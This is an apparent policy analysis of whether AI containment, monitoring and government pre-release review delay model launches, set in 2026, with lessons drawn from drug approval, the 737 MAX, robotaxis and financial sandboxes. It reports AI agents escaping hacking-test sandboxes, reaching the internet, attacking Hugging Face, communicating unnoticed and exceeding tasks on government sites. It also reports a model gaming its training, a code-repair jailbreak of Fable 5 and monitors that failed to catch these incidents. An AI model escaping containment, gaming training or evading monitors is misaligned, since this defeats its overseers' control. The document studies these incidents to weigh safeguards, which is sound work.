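Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI's later tests suggest that the safeguards its public products already had in July would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. These assessments support the claim that containment enables deployment, because the missing measures were fairly ordinary and their absence led to weeks of halted work.

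Under the avoided-halts formula, a check that adds one day saves time on average if it lowers the chance of a 39-day halt by more than about 2.6 percentage points (1/39). Confirming that a test environment has no internet connection probably takes less than a day and seems very likely to reduce the chance by that much. Two weeks of extra security work before testing would have to lower the chance by 36 points, which is much harder to be confident about.

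OpenAI could probably have waited longer with the least disruption on July 7, when the tests had already stopped and another week would have delayed only the tests. But the leaders handling the problem did not yet understand that agents had been communicating, so a longer wait might have led to the same repairs.

Early detection can also keep a halt short. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its training and went back to a version from three days earlier. That was a different kind of problem, but it set training back three days because staff caught it during the run. When problems go unnoticed for months, the company has much more to investigate. Anthropic had to search hundreds of millions of transcripts, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

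Monitoring also helped OpenAI restore access to an unreleased model built for long tasks. The company had paused its staff's use of the model, which kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox. On July 20, OpenAI said it had restored limited access with new monitoring in place.

However, counting the full length of a halt overstates the time that prevention would have saved. OpenAI said it slowed down in the summer because of the Hugging Face incident and evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. It would have needed stronger sandboxes for Astra even if no agent had escaped a test. If 25 of the 39 days went to work that Astra required anyway, the incident added only 14 days, and a one-day check would need to lower the chance of a halt by about 7 percentage points, instead of 2.6, to make up for the day it takes.

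The September pause raises the same difficulty. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. Finding and repairing these flaws would have taken time whenever it was done. Doing the work earlier might have avoided a halt if training could have continued alongside it, but that would have been risky if the flaws were serious. The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* also links the pause to agents that had exceeded their tasks on US government websites. If that is correct, a perfect sandbox for the research model might not have prevented the pause.

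Both companies also evaluated their monitors with hindsight. OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise the behaviour seen in July before using them to review past runs, and Anthropic chose which monitors to test after it knew what had gone wrong. Both can be fairly sure that they would catch the same incident again, but they have less reason to be sure about a different one. A research model reached the internet in September, even after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its sandboxes. OpenAI says it contained that incident, so the newer safeguards may have limited the damage without preventing the halt.

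### Testing as the source of the exposure

People who think safeguards slow deployment can argue from the same reports that the developers created much of the danger by testing for it, then lost weeks dealing with the results. All of the break-ins described above happened during hacking tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic had deliberately reduced their models' safeguards for those tests. When OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and software used with the model in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions.

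Third-party evaluation can add to this exposure because it puts a model with reduced safeguards into a sandbox that the developer does not run. Anthropic's four incidents and Meta's one happened in such tests. OpenAI also reported that its models had reached the internet during tests by Irregular and by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI had given the agents internet access so that the test would resemble a real attack, and it did the same in a separate test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. A stronger sandbox would not have prevented the AISI cases without also changing what AISI was trying to measure.

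OpenAI's agents first tried to get around the company's limits in May during ordinary training, when one of them had a spreadsheet task it could not complete without the internet. The objection therefore goes too far if it treats hacking tests as the only source of the problem. Cancelling the tests would have left that training in place and left OpenAI knowing less about which safeguards Astra needed. A developer could save time by skipping the tests only if it was willing to release the model without that knowledge.

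The incidents have made outside testing more demanding. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the sandbox before each evaluation and have the model try to escape from it under close supervision. It also asks them to confirm that each task has a solution, state clearly what the model may access, and monitor the model throughout. Anthropic gives no estimate of the added time. METR had ten business days to evaluate Opus 5.5. If the preparation took two days, a tester with the same amount of access would lose a fifth of it.

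Testers who prepare carefully may still lose time because of others' mistakes. All four of Anthropic's incidents came from one partner's tests, but the company paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, not just that partner's. The other testers had a stake in how well that partner secured its sandbox.

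## Government review before release

Governments have begun to examine frontier models before release, but the best-documented delay so far involved a model already on sale. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department order kept Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks. Scheduled reviews are newer and mostly secret, so outsiders know more about their rules than about how long they delay releases.

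### A voluntary review in the United States

American officials were testing models before any presidential order required it. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. That month, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. CAISI says its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched. No launch is known to have been delayed by these evaluations, but they were voluntary, so the developers did not have to wait for the results.

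On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told federal agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary review within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

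In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", a group that gets early access so that it can strengthen its cyber defences. Most news reports instead describe the 30 days as coming before public release. If the government had a model for 30 days and the partners then had it for three weeks, the public would get it 51 days after the government did. Only the part of those 51 days on the critical path would delay the launch.

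An earlier draft of the order allowed officials up to 90 days of access to a model before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The signed order reduced the limit to 30 days. This is not a deadline for a decision, because the order does not ask the agencies to approve or reject anything.

The review is formally voluntary, but the legal analysis *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (Mondaq, 2026) suggests that taking part could be close to mandatory in practice, since a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and scrutiny on national security grounds. OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 Sol that month fits this view. At the government's request, OpenAI first gave the model only to partners the administration had approved (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt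 lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*), even though the agencies had not yet finished designing the review.

*White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) describes weeks of uncertainty in July about the review process and which models it would cover. The administration finished the framework in early August, roughly on schedule, and invited companies to a meeting about it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But Fortune (2026) reported that officials did not plan to publish the framework, the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

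The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on three sources, that officials examine each model in a secure environment and that open-source models are exempt. The developer's staff can reportedly make only limited use of the model during the 30-day review. If so, the review can slow a company's research even when it does not delay public release.

Nobody has published the dates on which the government received each model and finished reviewing it, so the length of the reviews is unknown. Release dates give only a rough indication. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks later. If both models went through the review, the government must have either reviewed them partly at the same time or spent less than 30 days on the second.

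The secrecy may affect companies unequally. According to Fortune's source, only a handful attended when officials presented the framework. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this favours the big companies that have read the rules. They can prepare for a review, while a smaller developer may not know whether its model is covered. The order partly addresses this by letting any developer ask whether its model is covered. An exemption for open-source models would also spare some smaller developers the wait, though it would not give them a say in who gets early access to other companies' models.

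### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department sent the company a directive signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, needed an export licence to use Fable 5 or its more capable relative, Mythos 5, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Fortune reported that the rule also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

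Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not require the company to cut off Americans.

The stated reason was a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that limit what Fable 5 will do in cybersecurity. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

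Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, gives a fuller but openly critical account. He writes that the government heard about the jailbreak from Amazon, and that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to fix a piece of code. The model would find and repair security flaws, and an attacker could use the repairs to work out how to exploit the original code. He says Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 easily found the same flaws. The administration said Fable 5 could return once Anthropic fixed the problem. Mowshowitz thought a fix was impossible, because a model that writes secure code must be able to recognise insecure code.

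Access returned in stages. On June 26, the government eased some restrictions on Mythos 5, allowing a small group of American cybersecurity firms to use it, according to DW. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes as an 18-day standoff. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, Bove (2026) reported, so users had gone without it for 19 days. Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had pledged to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland.

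For most users abroad, the loss was the difference in capability between Fable 5 and the next best model. Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, which Mowshowitz reports was then the best available model on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Fable 5 had scored substantially higher. Nobody has published an estimate of how much money or work customers lost because of the gap. American users lost Fable 5 for just as long, but foreign organisations were worse off with Mythos 5, because Anthropic restored it only to vetted organisations in the United States.

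The model users got back was also more restricted, and it passed some routine coding and debugging tasks to Opus 4.8, according to RANE (2026). During the suspension, Anthropic had added terms to its privacy policy that let it check users' identities. Mowshowitz thinks the company was preparing to comply with the export controls.

Customers could not plan around the suspension either, because nobody knew how long it would last. A week into it, Mowshowitz estimated the chance that it would end by July 1 at just under 50%.

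### Why the suspension says little about testing times

The suspension was a discretionary act prompted by a report of a weakness, not by a scheduled government test. The Commerce Department used export law, and company executives negotiated an end to the suspension in Washington. According to Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known use of such powers in this way. US Representative Ted Lieu complained that the department had resorted "awkwardly" to an export law to hold back the models, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). He has proposed a bill that would require developers to report incidents to the government and follow a set procedure in response, ranging from slowing a system down to shutting it off.

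Officials did some review once the models were offline. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. But nobody has disclosed how the 18 days were divided between technical work and negotiation, so the case can't show how long a planned review would take. It is better evidence of what happens without a planned review, when a developer does not know in advance what officials will object to or what would satisfy them.

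A test before launch might have prevented the suspension, but by the avoided-halts formula, a review that delayed the launch by the full 30 days could not have saved time. A five-day delay would save time on average if the review lowered the chance of an 18-day halt by more than about 28 percentage points (5/18). With clear rules agreed beforehand, the government might also have accepted a model that repairs code, which would have avoided the halt.

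Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### How other rules compare

Most of the other rules that people cite in this dispute do not make a frontier developer wait for approval.

| Rule | What happens | Time limit | Known waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary government access before release | Up to 30 days | Unknown |
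| US export controls on Fable 5, June 2026 | Licence for every foreign user | None | 18 days until the government lifted them |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Voluntary promises about controls and outside checks | None for a release | No waiting period |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Yearly cycle | Audits have not begun |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Supervision, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | No approval step before release | None known |
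| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Checks before a system goes on the market | Duties postponed | Too early to measure |
| China's 2023 rules for generative AI | Security assessment and filing for some public services | Not established | Not established |

Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the Accord in September. Amodei writes that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks its promises can still release a model when it chooses. The Accord could delay a launch only if the company's own controls or auditors found a problem that the company decided to fix.

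A new model would not have to wait for an annual audit like the one in Illinois's SB 315, because the audit is scheduled by date rather than by release. A company that launches a new model every few weeks would release many between audits. The audit could still slow releases indirectly, by taking up the time of the staff who prepare them or by requiring repairs.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers can launch a general-purpose model without the European Commission's permission, though the Commission can demand information and restrict or withdraw the model. The threat of withdrawal may make developers more cautious before launch, but this would be hard to distinguish from the caution they would have shown anyway. Systems for high-risk uses such as hiring do have to pass checks before sale, so the requirements for them are more likely to cause a measurable delay. Those requirements have been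 postponed, so companies can't yet blame them for late products, though they may already be spending money to prepare.

China has the clearest compulsory step before launch. Under rules from 2023, companies must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Carvao describes this as part of a system tied to censorship and state control of information. Chinese waiting times, even if well recorded, would therefore be a poor guide to how long a test for hacking ability takes. A service's registration date alone doesn't show the wait, which also depends on when the company applied and how often it had to change its application.

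### Late launches in the European Union

European users have often received AI products late. In the best-known cases, regulators or companies gave privacy or competition law as the reason, although people sometimes cite the delays as proof that AI safety rules slow deployment.

| Product | What happened | Length | Law involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | OpenAI blocked the service after an order from Italy's data protection authority | About four weeks | Privacy |
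| Google's Bard, 2023 | It opened in the US and UK on March 21 and in the EU on July 13 | About 16 weeks | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | It arrived in the US in October 2024 and in the EU on March 31, 2025 | About five months | Competition |
| Siri AI, 2026 | Apple decided not to launch it in the EU | Open-ended | Competition |

These delays are upper limits on what the law caused. Google had planned to launch Bard in the EU in June 2023, but Ireland's data protection authority objected that it had too little information. Only about a month of the 16-week delay clearly followed from that objection. Apple's March 2025 update also added several European languages, so translation may account for part of that delay. Companies that dislike a law also have a reason to blame it for delays they would have had anyway.

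Apple's dispute over Siri AI shows that such a case may have little to do with safety rules. Mowshowitz reports that the Digital Markets Act would have required Apple to give rival companies' agents the same access to users' data as Siri has, and that Apple refused for security reasons. Faster safety testing would not have brought the product to Europe any sooner.

Europeans have also had to wait because of decisions made in the United States. The US government ordered the suspension of Fable 5 on AI security grounds, which cut Europeans off for 19 days. The European Commission did not confirm until about June 1 that it had an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land (2026). Anthropic had released the model to a small group of selected organisations in April, so the wait of roughly two months reflects the company's own staged release.

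### Amodei's proposed tests and waiting periods

In June 2026, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical inspections before they fly. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that failed mandatory tests, according to *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic proposed limiting the rules to a few large developers, those that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

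Amodei's November essay goes further. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises its five principles for legislation:

- Developers would assess risks when they start training or internally using a new frontier model, as well as when they release one.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
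- Independent evaluators would have access close to that of employees.
- Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the agency could extend the wait.
- The authorities could also stop training or deployment when a model reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards.

A company could sell a model to customers from the first day of the 60-to-90-day wait, but its own researchers could not use it to build the next model until the wait ended. Safety and security research could continue during the wait, as it can under the 14-day version Anthropic is trying out, according to Business Today's *Why Anthropic is slowing down its next AI model*.

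The effect on future models depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Let w be the length of the wait in days, and let s be the speed of research with the new model divided by the speed with the old one. If researchers carry on with the old model in the meantime, the next model arrives later by

delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 90-day wait delays its successor by 30 days and a 60-day wait delays it by 20. If it makes research three times as fast, the delays are 60 and 40 days. The rule would therefore slow development most when AI contributes most to it. Amodei wants this because he hopes to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. The rule would also have to cover competitors, who could otherwise buy access to the new model and use it in their own research while its developer waited.

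Some objections concern speed. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that review before release could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". He was responding to the government's testing plans in May, before Amodei's essay, but his warning applies even more to compulsory tests. *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing*, a blog post by the compliance firm Captain Compliance, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks slowing American releases by even a month could erode the country's lead. He still wants the government to see new capabilities early so that it can protect critical systems.

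Castro's objection applies most strongly to the power to block a model, because the summaries of the essay give no deadline for the tests. The waiting period is 90 days, but an agency that can extend it could make it much longer. Amodei answers the worry about China by arguing that the United States can slow its rival by other means, such as export controls on chips, and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

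Other critics worry that review would favor large firms. *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), an opinion column in The Blaze responding to Amodei's September essay, argues that large firms can absorb compliance costs and influence the standards more easily than new competitors. Thresholds like those Anthropic proposed in June would exempt most new companies at first, but a company that grew past them would face the full compliance burden just as it became a serious competitor.

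Another group of critics thinks the proposals are too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz worries that risk reports, like tests, would lack force, and expects that a company could satisfy a rule on them without taking it seriously. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If Mowshowitz is right, the tests would delay releases very little and would not make them much safer.

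Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from liability. Several states could then require their own tests, and a developer might have to wait for the slowest one to finish. A company that passed every review could still face a lawsuit, so official approval would remove less legal uncertainty for its customers than they might expect.

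### What makes a review slow

A review that is officially short can still take months. Carvao argues that testing before release becomes risky when it lacks legal limits, clear standards, timelines, a right of appeal and protection from political interference. The suspension of Fable 5 lacked nearly all of these safeguards, and the 2026 order provides only some.

A review deadline limits how long a developer must wait only if the law allows the developer to launch when the agency misses it; otherwise, the deadline is just a target. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Fox Business that reviews should take "a few days or a few weeks". But if the agency is understaffed, a short deadline can lead to a superficial test, which would save the developer time at the expense of safety.

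The number of testers matters because waits grow sharply when testers are nearly always busy, as the queue calculation showed. CAISI's 40 evaluations suggest it can handle more than an occasional model, but they don't show how many it could handle at once if review were compulsory. The 2026 order involved several agencies but set aside no money for the review, and it made all work under it subject to available funds.

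Vague criteria also cause delay, as Ball objected in June. The government has good reasons to keep some details of a hacking test classified, since attackers could learn from a published test what to look for and developers could train their models to pass it. But it could publish the kinds of ability it tests for and the steps of the process without revealing the questions. It has not published criteria for choosing trusted partners either, and the law firm A&O Shearman points out that the order contains none.

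The order gives developers no appeal. It states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer could not use it to challenge the NSA director's decision that a model is covered. An appeal would also take time, but it would give officials a reason to explain their decisions and developers an alternative to negotiating with a cabinet secretary. This matters most to companies on bad terms with the government. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that giving officials a say in early access could "open the door to potential weaponization" against such companies. Anthropic was already suing the Defense Department for labeling the company a supply chain risk when the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5. No public evidence proves that the dispute and the suspension were connected, but without published criteria or an appeal,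 Anthropic had little way to find out.

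## What testing and certification did to speed in other industries

Both sides of the dispute cite other industries, as in the exchange over a "DMV for AI". Several of these industries have decades of records, and some changed their rules in ways that let researchers measure the effects. Their experience suggests that hiring more reviewers can make approval much faster without removing any tests. It also suggests that a check can fail, and lead to a long halt, if the company under review controls what the reviewers know.

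### Medicines and the shortage of reviewers

In the United States, a drug company tests a new medicine on people, which takes years. It then sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose staff decide whether to approve the drug. Hiring more reviewers can shorten the FDA's review but not the trials.

In 1992, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies agreed to pay fees, and the FDA used the money to hire reviewers and promised to meet deadlines. *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the review staff grew from about 1,300 to 2,300 between 1993 and 2001. The median approval time for standard drugs, those without a significant advantage over existing ones, fell from 27 months to 14.

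If approval time had fallen in proportion to the rise in staff, it would have dropped to about 15 months (27/1.77), so the extra staff could explain most of the improvement. This is a rough check, because the deadlines began at the same time and the approval time includes months that companies spent answering the FDA's questions.

Approval was already getting faster before the act. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) estimates that the earlier trend alone would have reduced the average approval time from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 in 2002. The actual average in 2002 was 14.2 months, so the paper attributes roughly two-thirds of the fall to the act. Most of the act's effect came in the first five years.

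Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000, a period that includes 15 years without fees or deadlines. Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff, and the amount of funding seemed to matter much more than its source. The relationship can't hold indefinitely, since at that rate 1,000 extra staff would cut 33 months from a 27-month process. But it supports the view that a shortage of reviewers caused much of the delay.

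The money did not speed up every type of review. For standard drugs with entirely new active ingredients, the median approval time rose again after 1998, from about 13 months to 20. Approval times for biologics, such as vaccines, went up and down with no clear trend. GAO also found that the FDA's other work, including food and medical devices, received a smaller share of its budget. The drug reviewers had more work and less training, and many left. An AI testing agency that hired staff for one type of review could have similar problems in its other work.

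### Whether faster approval made medicines less safe

Faster approval would not be worthwhile if it let more dangerous drugs through. GAO and *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) compare drugs approved before and after the act. A black-box warning is the FDA's most serious warning on a drug label.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examines the FDA's review deadlines instead. The FDA had to finish nine in ten reviews on time or risk losing fees. For priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. The FDA's decisions showed no such rush before 1992. The paper also compares the later safety records of drugs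 approved in the two months before a deadline with those of other drugs. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected results of an earlier Carpenter study on the same question.

| Source | Drugs compared | Safety problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Approved in the eight years before the act or the eight years after | Withdrawal for safety reasons | 3.10% before, 3.47% after |
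| *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* | Approved before or after the act | New black-box warning or withdrawal | 21.2 per 100 before, 26.7 after |
| KFF Health News | 88 approved near a deadline and 226 others | Black-box warning or withdrawal | 15% near a deadline, 5% of the others |
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337 approved near a deadline or at other times | New black-box warning | Odds 3.27 times as high near a deadline |
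| Carpenter and colleagues | The same 337 | Withdrawal for safety reasons | Odds 6.92 times as high near a deadline |

The difference in GAO's main comparison is about one extra withdrawal for every 270 drugs, but the result depends heavily on the period. After the act, the withdrawal rate rose from 1.56% for drugs approved in 1993–1996 to 5.34% for those approved in 1997–2000. The FDA objected that there were too few withdrawals to support such comparisons. Comparisons over time also can't separate the effect of review speed from changes in the drugs or in how closely doctors watched for side effects.

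The deadline studies avoid some of these problems, but their results are disputed. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 paper's data contained clear errors and that its analysis omitted obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in this result. But the numbers in the earlier study are small (15% of 88 drugs is about 13, and 5% of 226 is about 11), so moving a few drugs from one group to the other would noticeably change the result.

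Deadlines clearly changed when the FDA made decisions, but it is unclear whether they harmed safety. A similar deadline for AI reviews could also lead to rushed approvals in the final days, particularly if the reviewing agency didn't get more staff.

### Faster trials through early advice

Regulators have also found a way to shorten the trials. In 2012, Congress created a "breakthrough therapy" designation for drugs that treat serious conditions and show early signs of working better than existing treatments. Senior FDA staff advise the drug's maker on designing the remaining trials, such as which patients to include and which results to measure, but the legal standard for approval stays the same.

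*Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2022) compared drugs that received the FDA's breakthrough therapy designation with similar drugs from before the programme, then subtracted the change over the same period among drugs that did not qualify. The designation shortened clinical development by 23% without increasing reported side effects per patient, and inexperienced companies benefited most. Breakthrough drugs spent an average of 32.9 months in the last phase of trials, so a 23% saving on that phase would be about seven and a half months, which the researchers value at more than $5 million per drug.

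In this case, advice saved time even though the FDA received no extra money for the programme. However, breakthrough drugs also had simpler trials, so part of the gain may have come from less testing, even though the legal standard did not change. Side effects per patient also don't show whether the drugs worked as well as others. One of the four authors works for the FDA.

### Boeing's 737 MAX and delegated certification

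The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. The agency lets manufacturers' employees do many of the checks on its behalf, which saves it from hiring specialists in every part of an aircraft. Boeing did much of the certification of its 737 MAX this way. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017, about five years after Boeing applied.

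The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software that could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the MAX from March 13, 2019, to November 18, 2020, just over 20 months.

Boeing had a strong reason to keep the review simple. Airlines did not want to pay for simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. The FAA could refuse certification, which METR cannot do for AI models, but this power was of little use while FAA staff did not know what the software could do.

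By the avoided-halts formula, an extra month of independent checking would have saved time on average if it lowered the chance of a 20-month grounding by more than 5 percentage points (1/20). That threshold is high for aircraft in general, because regulators rarely ground a whole model, but it is much easier to meet when the review covers new software that can move the controls in response to one faulty sensor.

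A failed check can also slow approval in other countries. Foreign regulators had long relied on the FAA's judgement, but several grounded the MAX before the FAA did and then did their own reviews. Chinese airlines did not resume commercial MAX flights until January 2023, nearly four years after China grounded the plane. Trade tensions may have caused part of that delay.

This single case can't show that delegation slows certification overall. Manufacturers' employees have helped certify many other aircraft without a disaster, and nobody has counted the months this saved. FAA engineers working alone might also have missed the flaw. The software was also only one reason the grounding lasted as long as it did. Investigators found other problems that Boeing had to fix, and the pandemic reduced airlines' need for aircraft from early 2020.

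To address the conflict of interest in this kind of arrangement, Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between an audit firm and an AI company. They also propose standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a separate non-profit body that would check auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. These measures would make auditors more independent, but they would not help much at the lowest audit level, where the auditor largely accepts what the company says.

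### Waymo and Cruise

Driverless cars are a closer comparison to AI agents, because their software changes after launch and companies can roll them out one city at a time. In California, a company needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless cars on public roads, and from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry paying passengers.

On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On October 24, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their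 safety. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country that week, and General Motors, its majority owner, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

Waymo kept its permits and expanded. By September 2026, it served the public in 14 American cities with more than 4,000 vehicles, according to RTTNews' *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026). It opens each city in stages. In July, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026) reported that the company would soon remove the human supervisors from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. Eight weeks later, it began inviting members of the public to ride in all of these cities except Las Vegas. Tens of thousands of people had signed up, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

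Waymo's San Diego launch is a small test of whether state approval caused a delay. Waymo needed the CPUC's permission to carry passengers there and received it by mid-August (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). It then opened in San Diego on the same day as in Denver and Tampa, which are outside California. The approval does not seem to have delayed the San Diego launch, though Waymo may have timed all three launches around the approval.

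Waymo publishes safety data every quarter. The data through June 2026 cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

| Measure | Waymo | Human drivers in the same areas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with injuries, per million miles | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | Not given | Not given | 95% fewer |
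| Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, over the whole distance | 15 | About 404 | 96% fewer |

At these rates, Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence on deaths is weaker because human drivers would have caused only about three over this distance, at the US rate of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles.

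Waymo produces the comparison itself, but outsiders can partly check it because federal rules require companies to report crashes involving driverless cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo also studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Waymo staff helped write the study, so it was not fully independent.

El Español suggests that good data may make it easier to get permits in new cities. This is plausible, but Waymo's success does not prove that publishing data sped up its expansion, because Waymo and Cruise differed in other ways. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, four years before Cruise was founded, so it had much longer to test its cars. Cruise was under pressure to grow quickly and was entering many cities in 2023. It was also unlucky that another driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of one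 of its cars. The regulator's complaint concerned Cruise's honesty as well as its driving, so a franker company might have faced a shorter suspension after the same crash.

Both companies had passed the same state checks 75 days before Cruise lost its permits, so the checks don't explain why one company grew and the other stopped. Their conduct after approval probably mattered more, including how closely they watched their cars and what they told the regulator.

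### The UK's regulatory sandbox for financial firms

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory sandbox for financial firms. Each firm gets a case officer and tests its product on a limited number of customers for six months.

*Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studied the first five groups of entrants, 118 firms that the FCA accepted between November 2016 and April 2019. After entering, firms raised about 15% (roughly $700,000) more capital than firms that did not enter. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. A later version of the research, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, adds that entrants were more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

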